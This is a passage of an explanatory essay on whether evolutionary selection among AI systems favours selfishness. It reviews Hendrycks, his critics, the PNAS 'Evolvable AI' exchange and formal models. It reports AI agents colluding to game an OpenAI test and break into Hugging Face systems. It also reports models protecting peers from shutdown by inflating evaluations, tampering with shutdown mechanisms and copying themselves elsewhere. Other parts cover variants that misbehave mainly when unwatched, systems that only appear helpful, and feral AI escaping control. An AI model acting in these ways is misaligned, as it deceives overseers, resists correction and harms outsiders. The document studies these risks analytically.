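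According to Henry, the investigators looked for free riding and didn't find it. If so, free riding was rarer here than in most human groups of this size. But an agent loses little by sharing information, and a shared file is just as useful to its owner afterwards. The harder test is whether agents would give up something they still needed, and there are only a few such cases.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators covered about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to AI systems, including one of the models that had taken part in the attack. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that they weren't confident they would have noticed if that model had lied in its analysis.

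### What could explain the sacrifices

None of these sacrifices was altruism in the biological sense. An agent that ends its run loses a score on one task, whereas a worker bee that stings a mammal loses any further chance to help her relatives reproduce. The model the agent runs on is unchanged, and OpenAI can start more copies. The lost score would affect fitness only if OpenAI used such scores to decide which models to keep or how to train them.

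i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) retold the cases in November, and the Arabic edition of i24NEWS gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Companies train their models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it. The models have also read countless human accounts of solidarity and sacrifice. And some developers train agents in groups and reward them for a shared result, which can favour an agent that sacrifices itself so that the group succeeds.

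Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and the cases fit more than one of them. The agents that hesitated and then yielded to pressure seem agreeable, but others volunteered without any pressure. Of these explanations, only training with shared rewards would involve selection for self-sacrifice, much as Muir selected for gentler hens by choosing whole cages. A developer could test that explanation by training the same model with individual rewards and with shared ones, then putting copies of each version in the same situation.

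Cassel and colleagues also suggest that an agent may regard the whole group as itself. If so, it sacrifices nothing for others by ending its run, just as a person sacrifices nothing for others by putting down one tool to pick up another.

### Why helping a copy differs from helping a person

Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with one another, so the sacrifices don't contradict his view. When selection acts on how models treat their copies, it can favour extreme sacrifice among them, as it favoured sharing among Waibel's cloned robots. It can do this without also favouring behaviour that helps people.

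An agent that cares only about its copies will also behave like one that cares about everybody as long as both meet only their own copies, like the shopkeepers who gave all their regulars the right change. To tell them apart, we have to see how they treat anyone who isn't a copy. In July 2026 the agents helped one another at the expense of OpenAI, which wanted an honest test, and Hugging Face, which wanted to keep intruders out.

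Cassel and colleagues tested how five models treat other AI agents in seven settings, such as sharing computing time or supervising an agent that had received abusive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 did something considerate in 38% of cases, and the other models did so in 27–32%. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than other models, but Grok treated other Grok models worse.

In one setting, Claude could give resources to another agent. It did so 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude was therefore responding to the label rather than to anything the other agent did. Clune's digital organisms could evolve accurate ways of recognising their own kind, but a label is easy to fake, so a free rider could use one to get help.

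This preference could harm people indirectly. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose AI agent negotiates with its customers' agents. If the lender's agent offers better terms to agents from its own model family, customers who use another company's model will pay more for their loans.

Nothing in these tests selected for favouring one's own family, so the preference must come from training or from how the models interpret the prompt, but Cassel and colleagues don't know which. They also stress that they measured behaviour, and that a model may comfort another agent because it avoids anything that looks like harm or because it is helpful in general. A model that learned to be helpful by interacting with people might also help other AI systems, in which case kindness among AI systems would be a by-product of kindness to people and wouldn't threaten it.

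One result that Cassel and colleagues review fits this more hopeful view. In trust games that Xie and colleagues ran in 2024, most language-model agents sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. But that experiment, like most of the others, didn't make an agent choose between another AI system and the people it worked for. *Peer Preservation* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) did, by giving models the chance to protect another model from being shut down. All eight leading models tested sometimes protected the other model, by inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying the model elsewhere against their operators' wishes.

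## Whether AI development selects as nature does

As far as anyone knows, no developer selected models for protecting one another from shutdown. The trait could still spread if models that have it leave more successors than models that don't, which depends on how selection acts on AI lineages. Hendrycks expects selection to act much as it does on wild animals, with nothing to favour kindness towards people. His critics think AI lineages are more like livestock, whose breeding people control.

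### Reciprocity, kin selection and group selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature, such as reciprocity, kin selection and group selection, may lead AI systems to cooperate with one another but not with people.

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity will last only as long as people have something to offer. AI systems far more capable than any human would gain little from working with us, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens. Biological evidence supports part of this argument. Soybean plants feed much simpler bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and people keep bees for honey. Partnerships can therefore survive a large gap in ability, but they can weaken when one partner needs the other less, as when plants get extra nutrients elsewhere. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, hardware and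 repairs, and Hendrycks's argument will apply to the extent that this dependence declines.

Remaining useful to AI systems might not be enough for humans, however. Hendrycks remarks that we wouldn't want them to treat us as we treat cows. Farmers feed cattle, protect them and breed them in huge numbers, so both species benefit in terms of offspring, but this kind of mutual benefit doesn't guarantee anyone a good life.

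Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". This reverses Hamilton's rule, which requires the ratio to be smaller than relatedness, and the revised paper repeats the error. Taken literally, his sentence would make altruism easiest between strangers, because any positive ratio exceeds a relatedness of zero. His conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake, because relatedness between a person and an AI system is zero, so under the correct rule kin selection can't favour any sacrifice by one for the other. But the same is true of clover and bees, which help each other for a different reason.

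He also expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another. This is plausible because copies of a model are as closely related as possible, though Taylor's result about crowding limits it. If a bank needs 50 copies of a model and already runs 50, one copy can't increase that number by helping another. Helping would increase the number of copies only if it brought the model work that a rival model would otherwise get.

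*Evolutionary Pressures*, in Hendrycks's AI Safety Book, seems to take a different view of relatedness. It states that organisms can evolve altruism towards relatives, but that selection on information, the kind relevant to AI, has no similar mechanism and tends to produce selfishness. If this claim is about how AI agents behave, it is mistaken, because relatedness measures shared information and copies of software share nearly all of it. If it means only that information spreads when it promotes its own copying, the same is true of the genes in a sterile worker ant, which behaves altruistically.

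His argument about group selection has two parts. First, a group of AI systems and people will lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the people contribute something useful. Second, competition makes groups kind to insiders and vicious to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees, and AI systems will probably see one another as the insiders. But the competing groups could also be companies or countries, each with its own people and AI systems. A company whose AI agents cheat its employees would then do worse than a company whose agents don't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one company, but they sided with one another and harmed that company's test.

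All three arguments leave open whether an AI lineage that helps people gets more copies as a result. A trait for helping another species spreads if enough of the benefit comes back to the helper (*fb > c*, in the earlier notation). People can make that return large by keeping the systems that help them and dropping the rest. Hendrycks presents such incentives, along with artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents, as promising ways to counteract evolution. But policing in honeybees is part of what determines which traits evolve, and these measures would play the same role in AI if people continued to decide which systems get copied.

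### How Darwinian AI development is

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this tells us little about the result. They use a scheme by another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they copy themselves without varying. Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with clear cases comes to roughly this:

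| Dimension | Clear cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Arise by mutation and recombination | Engineers design many of them |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many lineages, as developers borrow ideas |
| Selection | Nobody sets the criterion | People choose, with some foresight |

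Another of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions is how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI may be a marginal case here too. A model can spread, as Internet Explorer once did, because its maker already controls the software people use.

Only the last row of the table has much relevance to selfishness. Borrowing across lineages and large changes make AI evolution less like that of animals, but they could spread a selfish trait faster. The two lineages of bacterial partners that became parasites seem to have done so by acquiring genes from other bacteria. A company can likewise copy a rival's deceptive but profitable design in one step. Boudry and Friederich themselves consider the direction that people give to selection the most important difference.

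For that reason they compare AI to domesticated animals. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Dogs are more clearly domesticated, because owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, which gives gentle dogs an advantage. AI systems also meet this definition so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire.

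Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection will act on AI, then predicts the outcome from what happens when nobody directs selection. This criticism is fair. In an appendix, Hendrycks says the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. The distinction matters little for deciding whether a population will evolve, but it does matter for predicting whether the population will become aggressive or tame.

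The reply doesn't answer Hendrycks's main story, because the AI agents in it are domesticated. The lax firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, so the agent may be perfectly obedient, and competitors copy the design because it makes money. Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, and mention fighting dogs and weapons that an army might breed to be lethal. Domestication favours whatever suits the people who control reproduction. They have a reason to reject systems that disobey them, but outsiders have little protection unless customers or the law make harming outsiders unprofitable.

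### Markets and escapes

Competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became much safer while companies and countries competed over them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Aviation is an unusually favourable case, however, because airline passengers share the risk and nobody can hide a crash. Someone who buys from a dishonest AI salesman may never discover the dishonesty. Nuclear power is a better comparison for harm to outsiders, since an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Regulation played a large part in making nuclear power safer, so its record gives more reason for confidence in regulated competition than in competition alone.

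Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in countless ways, while a reactor can fail in a few well-understood ones. Engineers also can't see how the AI system works inside. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes, although some experiments went wrong, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

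Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AI systems become feral, like domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to become selfish and resist being switched off. They say human error or a rogue actor could bring this about.

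They add that escaped AI systems might avoid blind selection by planning their own evolution. But if several AI lineages each design their own successors, those whose designs produce the most copies will still become the most common. Similarly, the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model could evolve careless methods even if everyone in them were intelligent, honest and planned ahead. Hendrycks predicts an extreme version, in which AI systems that can edit their own values lose out unless they value their own spread above everything else. A single planner could prevent this selection only if it controlled all the others.

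### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. They argue that AI able to evolve may soon emerge from current trends. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under absolute and centralised human control.

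Müller and colleagues' examples of ecosystem selection include Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. Müller and colleagues also think some current techniques are moving toward ecosystem selection, especially the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that evolves AI agents for writing software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result on coding problems. Agents that do well are more likely to have offspring. Since the agents write code, they can also get better at improving themselves.

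Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because researchers chose the coding problems. He is right by either side's definition. But the breeder now only chooses a test, and Muir's egg breeders also chose a test that left out something important.

Boudry also answers Müller and colleagues' objections to the comparison with livestock. One is that farmers select for traits like milk or coat colour, which don't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill and rebelliousness are separate traits, but it doesn't show much about general intelligence, because a better chess program can't use its skill to mislead its owner or get around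 a security system.

A second objection concerns models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors choosing what to copy, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to how thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan. Because the farmers wanted different things, they produced many breeds instead of one. Such differences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish disposition. But where most users reward the same thing, such as flattery, many people choosing independently could still push AI systems in the same direction.

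A third objection is that even if a developer selects for docility, the platforms that use its models may select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that people would then be breeding harmful AI on purpose, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. He is right that this isn't blind evolution, but the distinction makes little difference to the person who becomes addicted.

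In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but Boudry thought the others had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects in his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, that delay can do harm too. For example, some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. This part of the exchange is about policy and doesn't settle what selection will favour.

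### What a breeder can't see

Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings. Boudry agrees, but points out that until recently all breeders selected this way.

Even in animals, good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Muir's selected hens, for example, were gentler in their cages but not in staged contests. Judging AI systems by their behaviour is harder still if some behave well only during tests. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 variants and discards those it catches misbehaving. Each test catches 90% of the variants that misbehave openly, but only 10% of those that usually behave well when watched.

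| | At the start | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well behaved | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Misbehave openly | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Misbehave mostly unobserved | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The tests cut the share of misbehaving variants from 10% to 1%, but hidden misbehaviour makes up 90% of the misbehaviour that remains, compared with 10% at the start. Hidden misbehaviour can increase if it also raises a variant's score. If the higher score led the developer to make 20% more copies of variants with hidden misbehaviour each round, their number would grow by 8% a round (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) despite the testing.

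Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that an AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain how selfishness evolves. Their reply works against an argument about scheming agents, but the example requires only variants whose faults differ in how easily a test reveals them. The robots that evolved to dim their lights near food also did so without planning to deceive anyone.

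They also say that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. How likely this is depends on how good the tests are and how much the hidden selfishness raises the score, but nobody in the exchange gives figures for either. Rana and Singh (2026) make a similar complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system can evolve enough to warrant controls.

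### What machine learning selects

The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that machine learning selects parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), designs and training methods, not whole systems that struggle to survive. Many products combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, so no single lasting agent has a future to protect. Boudry concludes that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving people, since its later spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

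Drexler's description fits the training process well, but Boudry's conclusion doesn't always follow. Companies also choose among whole models when they decide which to release or retire. When developers train a model on what people responded to, successful deception can affect the next version. In El and Zou's experiment, models trained on winning messages became more deceptive. The training kept parameter changes that made winning messages more likely, and some of those changes made the messages less honest, whether or not any model wanted to survive.

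Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also thinks AI development selects for something other than survival. A language model first learns to predict the next word in human-written text. Developers then adjust it to give more of the answers people prefer. Neither step rewards a model for gathering resources or defeating rivals. People adopt technologies that are useful to them, so Heylighen expects AI to become submissive or sycophantic, which he calls the opposite of selfish.

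This is a good reason to doubt that training will produce a desire for power for its own sake. But sycophancy isn't the opposite of selfishness as Hendrycks uses the word. Heylighen himself says that chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, and that some users have developed psychosis or killed themselves. If people keep using a chatbot because it agrees with them, a trait that harms them is also helping the chatbot spread. Selection for usefulness protects users only as far as they can tell what is useful to them. Hendrycks makes a similar point when he lists "only appearing useful" among the traits likely to spread.

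Boudry also argues that AI systems have goals only in a narrow sense. An animal wants to survive in every situation, whereas a language model will wait indefinitely for a request. That describes a chatbot better than an agent working on a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need an animal's drive to survive to cause trouble. People had given them tasks, but nobody had asked them to work together or to investigate how the scoring worked.

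### How close AI is to going feral

At present, different people select AI systems at different stages:

| Stage | What varies | What decides which variants last |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Parameters | Predicting text and pleasing raters, or other goals that developers set |
| Release | Finished models | Company decisions, influenced by customers and regulators |
| Open-weight use | Modified copies | Choices of many separate users |
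| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | Coding tests that researchers chose |
| Feral AI | Self-made copies | Whatever survives and spreads |

The first four are forms of breeder selection, though in the third no single breeder is in charge. To reach the last, an AI lineage would have to copy itself to machines its owners didn't control, find enough computing power to keep running, produce variants that spread at different rates, and continue for many generations.

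Researchers have seen parts of this separately. Some models copied another model elsewhere to protect it, and the agents in July broke into another company's systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces and tests modified agents. But neither side in the PNAS exchange claims that AI is already evolving outside human control. The July agents were misbehaving copies that OpenAI had started, and an agent that escapes its restrictions isn't feral in the relevant sense until it reproduces outside human control.

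Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve unless somebody programmed it, but it might take far fewer. In the slime mould experiment, free riders evolved in most lines within about 290 generations, starting from a single clone. Selection can work quickly on differences that already exist, as the Siberian foxes show, and language models already have much of the relevant variation because they learned from human text how people lie and seek power. But an escaped AI lineage would start with whatever docility its breeders had given it, which might take time to disappear.

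Once such a lineage existed, it would be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues compare the problem to antibiotic resistance, since any measure that destroys most copies leaves those best at evading it. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. The comparison is useful because the contest over computer viruses has lasted decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is weaker evidence, because we can't count the species that parasites did wipe out. A parasite can also do enormous damage without causing extinction, as the myxoma virus did among Australia's rabbits.

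### People and AI as a single organism

A few biologists have asked whether people and AI might merge instead. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports that Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think the two could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes whose fusion produced complex cells, though they regard the idea as speculative. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had earlier described how such a merger could begin. Parents would pass their AI's algorithms on to their children's devices, so children would inherit AI along with genes. If families with more helpful AI had more children, selection could act on the combination of family and AI. This differs from the transition that Szathmáry fears, in which AI replaces or dominates people. Little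 of Rainey's scenario describes AI today, since millions of unrelated people use the same model, they can switch to another, and a model's spread hardly depends on how many children its users have. Even if families did inherit their AI, selection would favour AI that helped its own family reproduce, which might not be what the family wanted and need not benefit other families. The bacterium *Wolbachia*, for example, became less harmful to the flies that inherit it but continued to destroy the eggs of uninfected females that mate with infected males.

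## Formal models of selection among AI systems and their users

Hendrycks and his critics argue mostly by analogy with animals. A few researchers have instead built mathematical models in which AI systems spread, people respond, and selection acts on the AI systems, the people, or both. Nobody has fitted any of these models to data, so they show what follows from their assumptions but not how likely those outcomes are.

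### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a working paper from November, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI that makes sacrifices to help people. In their model, an AI lineage consists of many copies with the same inherited tendency to help. In each period, some copies help people, which uses resources they could have used to make more copies. The others are self-directed and use all their resources for copying. Occasionally a failure affects the whole lineage at once, for instance because of a fault in the copies' shared software. People then restore some of the copies, mostly the ones that helped them.

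A hypothetical example shows why selection can favor helpfulness. In 90% of periods, the number of self-directed copies grows by a factor of 2 and the number of helpful copies by a factor of 1.5. In the other 10%, a failure reduces the self-directed copies to a tenth of their number and leaves the number of helpful ones unchanged. The table shows three lineages that start with 100 copies and go through nine normal periods and one failure.

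| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Copies after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0.1 | 5,120 |
| 30% | × 1.85 | × 0.37 | 9,392 |
| All | × 1.5 | × 1 | 3,844 |

The lineage with 30% helpful copies grows fastest. After 100 periods with ten failures, it would be more than 400 times as large as the self-directed lineage. A self-directed copy leaves more successors per period on average, 1.81 compared with 1.45 for a helpful one, but this average is misleading because growth compounds, and a single failure cancels more than three doublings. Helping people works like insurance, lowering growth a little in normal periods and preventing a much larger loss in bad ones.

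A mixed strategy protects a lineage only if its copies act independently. Lo and Zhao show that this protection is lost if all the copies make the same choice in each period. In the example, the fully self-directed lineage would then grow fastest. This is a serious limitation because copies of one model often behave alike. Gemini's copies, for example, free rode on almost every move in the tournament with short matches.

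For selection to favor helpful AI, people must also direct their help to the copies that helped them, much as soybeans feed the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. If helpful AI made people richer and those people then supported all AI systems equally, self-directed lineages would get the same support without helping anyone.

### How helpfulness can disappear

If people help only after failures, the share of helpful copies that grows fastest is

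p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is more than 1. Here p is the probability of a failure, and c is the fraction of normal growth that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s, which must be above ½, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's ability to recover unaided is h, measured as a fraction of what human restoration provides. In the invented example, p is 0.1, c is 0.25, s is 10/11 and h is zero, which gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

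In the example, helpfulness disappears if people's accuracy, s, falls below about 76%, because self-directed copies then get too much of the help. People have to be more accurate when failures are rarer. With failures in 2% of periods and a 10% loss from helping, they need an accuracy of about 86%, and even with perfect accuracy, only 20% of copies are helpful. Rewards in normal periods can make selection favour helping by every copy, if helpful copies can expect enough extra resources to offset what they lose by helping.

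Helpfulness also disappears if AI systems can recover from failures well enough by themselves. In the example, if helpful copies still have a factor of 1 in a failure, the best share of helpful copies is zero once self-directed copies recover unaided to more than about 0.31. In Lo and Zhao's version, the ability to recover benefits both kinds of copy equally, and the best share reaches zero when the factors are 0.4 for self-directed copies and 1.3 for helpful ones. If failures occur in 2% of periods and helping puts a copy at a 10% disadvantage, the best share is zero once a lineage can recover about a fifth as well alone as with human restoration.

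A lineage may also be able to gain this independence by giving up some growth. In the example, a helpful copy gives up 0.25 of its normal growth and gains 0.9 in a failure, or 3.6 for each unit it gives up. If giving up growth to build, say, backup systems brought more than 3.6 per unit, selection would favour lineages that built backups and didn't help people at all.

Even without better technology, AI lineages may outgrow the help people can give. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies. As the AI population grows, each copy's share of that help shrinks, while its ability to recover unaided stays the same. If the population can keep growing without human help, helpfulness eventually disappears. This wouldn't happen if the help were like a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

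People might also stop rewarding helpful systems. To reward them, someone has to check which systems are helpful, and in the model, people who check have fewer children than they otherwise would. If everyone benefits equally from the better AI that results, people who don't check free ride on those who do, and checking dies out. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to change which AI lineages succeed. This result assumes that people inherit the habit of checking and that each person who checks bears the burden alone. A regulator funded by taxes would spread that burden among everyone.

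### Some helpfulness may not be enough

Selection can favour some helpfulness but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity by AI speeds up human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as a helpful copy does good, at least half of the copies must be helpful to keep the human population from shrinking once AI outweighs all other influences on population growth. The invented lineage would settle at 30% helpful copies, so the human population would then shrink.

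If AI lineages can't recover from failures without human help, a shrinking human population can restore fewer copies after each failure, so the AI population shrinks too, and the human population never falls to zero. But if AI can both recover and outgrow people without human help, the human population can fall towards zero.

The outcome can also depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, a larger human population could provide more help after failures, which favoured more helpful AI. In 52% of the simulations, AI became as helpful as people needed within ten human generations. In the others, AI could become abundant, and therefore harmful, before it was helpful enough.

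To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI couldn't recover unaided and that people gave no rewards in normal periods. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9% of the combinations, but enough for people to survive in only 2.4%. The 2.4% rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent failures, more accurate restoration, a smaller burden from helping and a lower requirement for survival. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't estimates of humanity's chances.

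The most pessimistic results also depend on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people, which the model doesn't derive from any process such as competition for electricity or land. A copy that spends all its resources on making more copies could do great harm through such competition, or it could do very little.

### When strong penalties backfire

Lo and Zhao also model breeder selection, in which people limit the spread of systems they judge to be self-directed. If people judge a system self-directed, it loses a fraction of its growth, called the penalty. In their numerical example, people misjudge one system in ten. A compliant system gives up 10% of its growth to help people, a second kind gives up 15% to appear helpful without being so, and a third gives up 20% to spread through channels that people don't control. The table shows each system's growth relative to that of a self-directed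 system with no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | **0.891** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | **0.819** | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow faster if the penalty is weaker. A stronger penalty favours systems that only appear helpful, because people sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake but, in this model, never penalise the fakes.

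Strong penalties therefore backfire because people misjudge systems. If they never did, compliant systems would grow at 0.9 whatever the penalty and would always beat the fakes. But if appearing helpful took less effort than being helpful, no penalty could make compliance the best strategy. A developer could therefore improve the outcome by judging systems more accurately or by making compliance harder to fake. Increasing the penalty alone might make the outcome worse.

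Even when penalties produce helpful AI, it may not stay helpful once people lose control and breeder selection gives way to ecosystem selection. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 5% per AI generation, failures are rare and people treat all systems alike. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value. Those 50 generations could fit into one human generation.

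### AI that designs its successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, each lineage keeps the same tendency to help from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

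Fitness need not increase in this model. It falls in every generation if each program designs only one successor and that successor is always slightly worse. A program's long-term success depends on the compounded growth of its descendants, so one that does well itself but designs poor successors will eventually lose.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level any program could reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself exactly. Locked copies preserve the fitness their lineage has reached, and the fittest eventually outgrow all other programs.

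A program's high fitness benefits people only if they reward the right things. If a program can gain resources by deceiving human judges as well as through real ability, selection favours both. Harris therefore suggests giving out computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks. This would remove the reward for fooling a judge, but an objective score can still leave out something important, as egg counts did.

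High average fitness doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because one bad program might cause it even if nearly all the others have reached the highest fitness. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, so it can't represent cooperation like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Selection among the people who use AI

AI can also change which human behaviour succeeds. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) models this effect. Players in groups of five can each pay 1 into a common fund like the one in Gürerk's experiment. If the fund is multiplied by 3, a player gets back only 0.6 of their own contribution, and a player gains by contributing only if the fund is multiplied by more than 5. AI agents that follow fixed rules replace some of a player's neighbours, while selection acts on the human players.

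Making the AI agents always contribute didn't make the players contribute more. Each player received more from the fund, but still got back only 0.6 of whatever they contributed themselves. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they evolved to make the agents contribute while free riding themselves. This result depends on the agents paying for their own contributions. If players had to pay for them, they would have the same reason to make their agents free ride as to free ride themselves.

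Players did become more cooperative when the agents copied them. Suppose two of a player's four neighbours are AI agents that contribute whenever the player does. By paying 1, the player adds 3 to the fund, which becomes 9 after multiplication, and the player's share of that is 1.8. If a fraction ρ of the player's k neighbours are such agents, contributing pays when the fund is multiplied by more than

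(k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

which is 5 without AI and 1.67 when half the neighbours are copying agents. The copying agents in effect create assortment. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, the researchers ran each condition 100 times and examined behaviour after 10,000 generations. They assumed that agents could observe and copy players perfectly, which real systems couldn't do.

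In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use the indirect evolutionary approach to study how AI could change people's preferences. People meet at random and play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. One kind of agent, a "moral AI", can only cooperate, while the other can cooperate or defect. Everyone can see which kind their partner uses. Strict rules can be an advantage in this model because they make others willing to cooperate with the agent's user, whereas in Hendrycks's story of the two firms, the agent with stricter rules is at a disadvantage.

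Ao and Wu's illustration uses the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 3 points more than its material payoff and cooperate if they think their partner is at least 50% likely to do so. If only 30% of people are conditional cooperators and there is no AI, everyone free rides and earns 1 point.

When moral AI becomes available, the model predicts that about 53% of conditional cooperators will adopt it. Other conditional cooperators then cooperate with them, but selfish people exploit them. Conditional cooperators' average earnings rise from 1 to 1.10, but selfish people's rise to 1.64, so selfish preferences spread. Once conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses moral AI. Everyone free rides and earns 1 again, but there are fewer conditional cooperators than at the start.

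Moral AI undermines itself here because its users can't avoid people who exploit them. Ao and Wu also examine a version of the model in which people can see which AI a partner uses and then refuse to deal with that partner. Everybody may then adopt moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. If so, selfish people earn no more than conditional cooperators, and selection between the two stops. But this version also allows outcomes where selfish people still do better, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.
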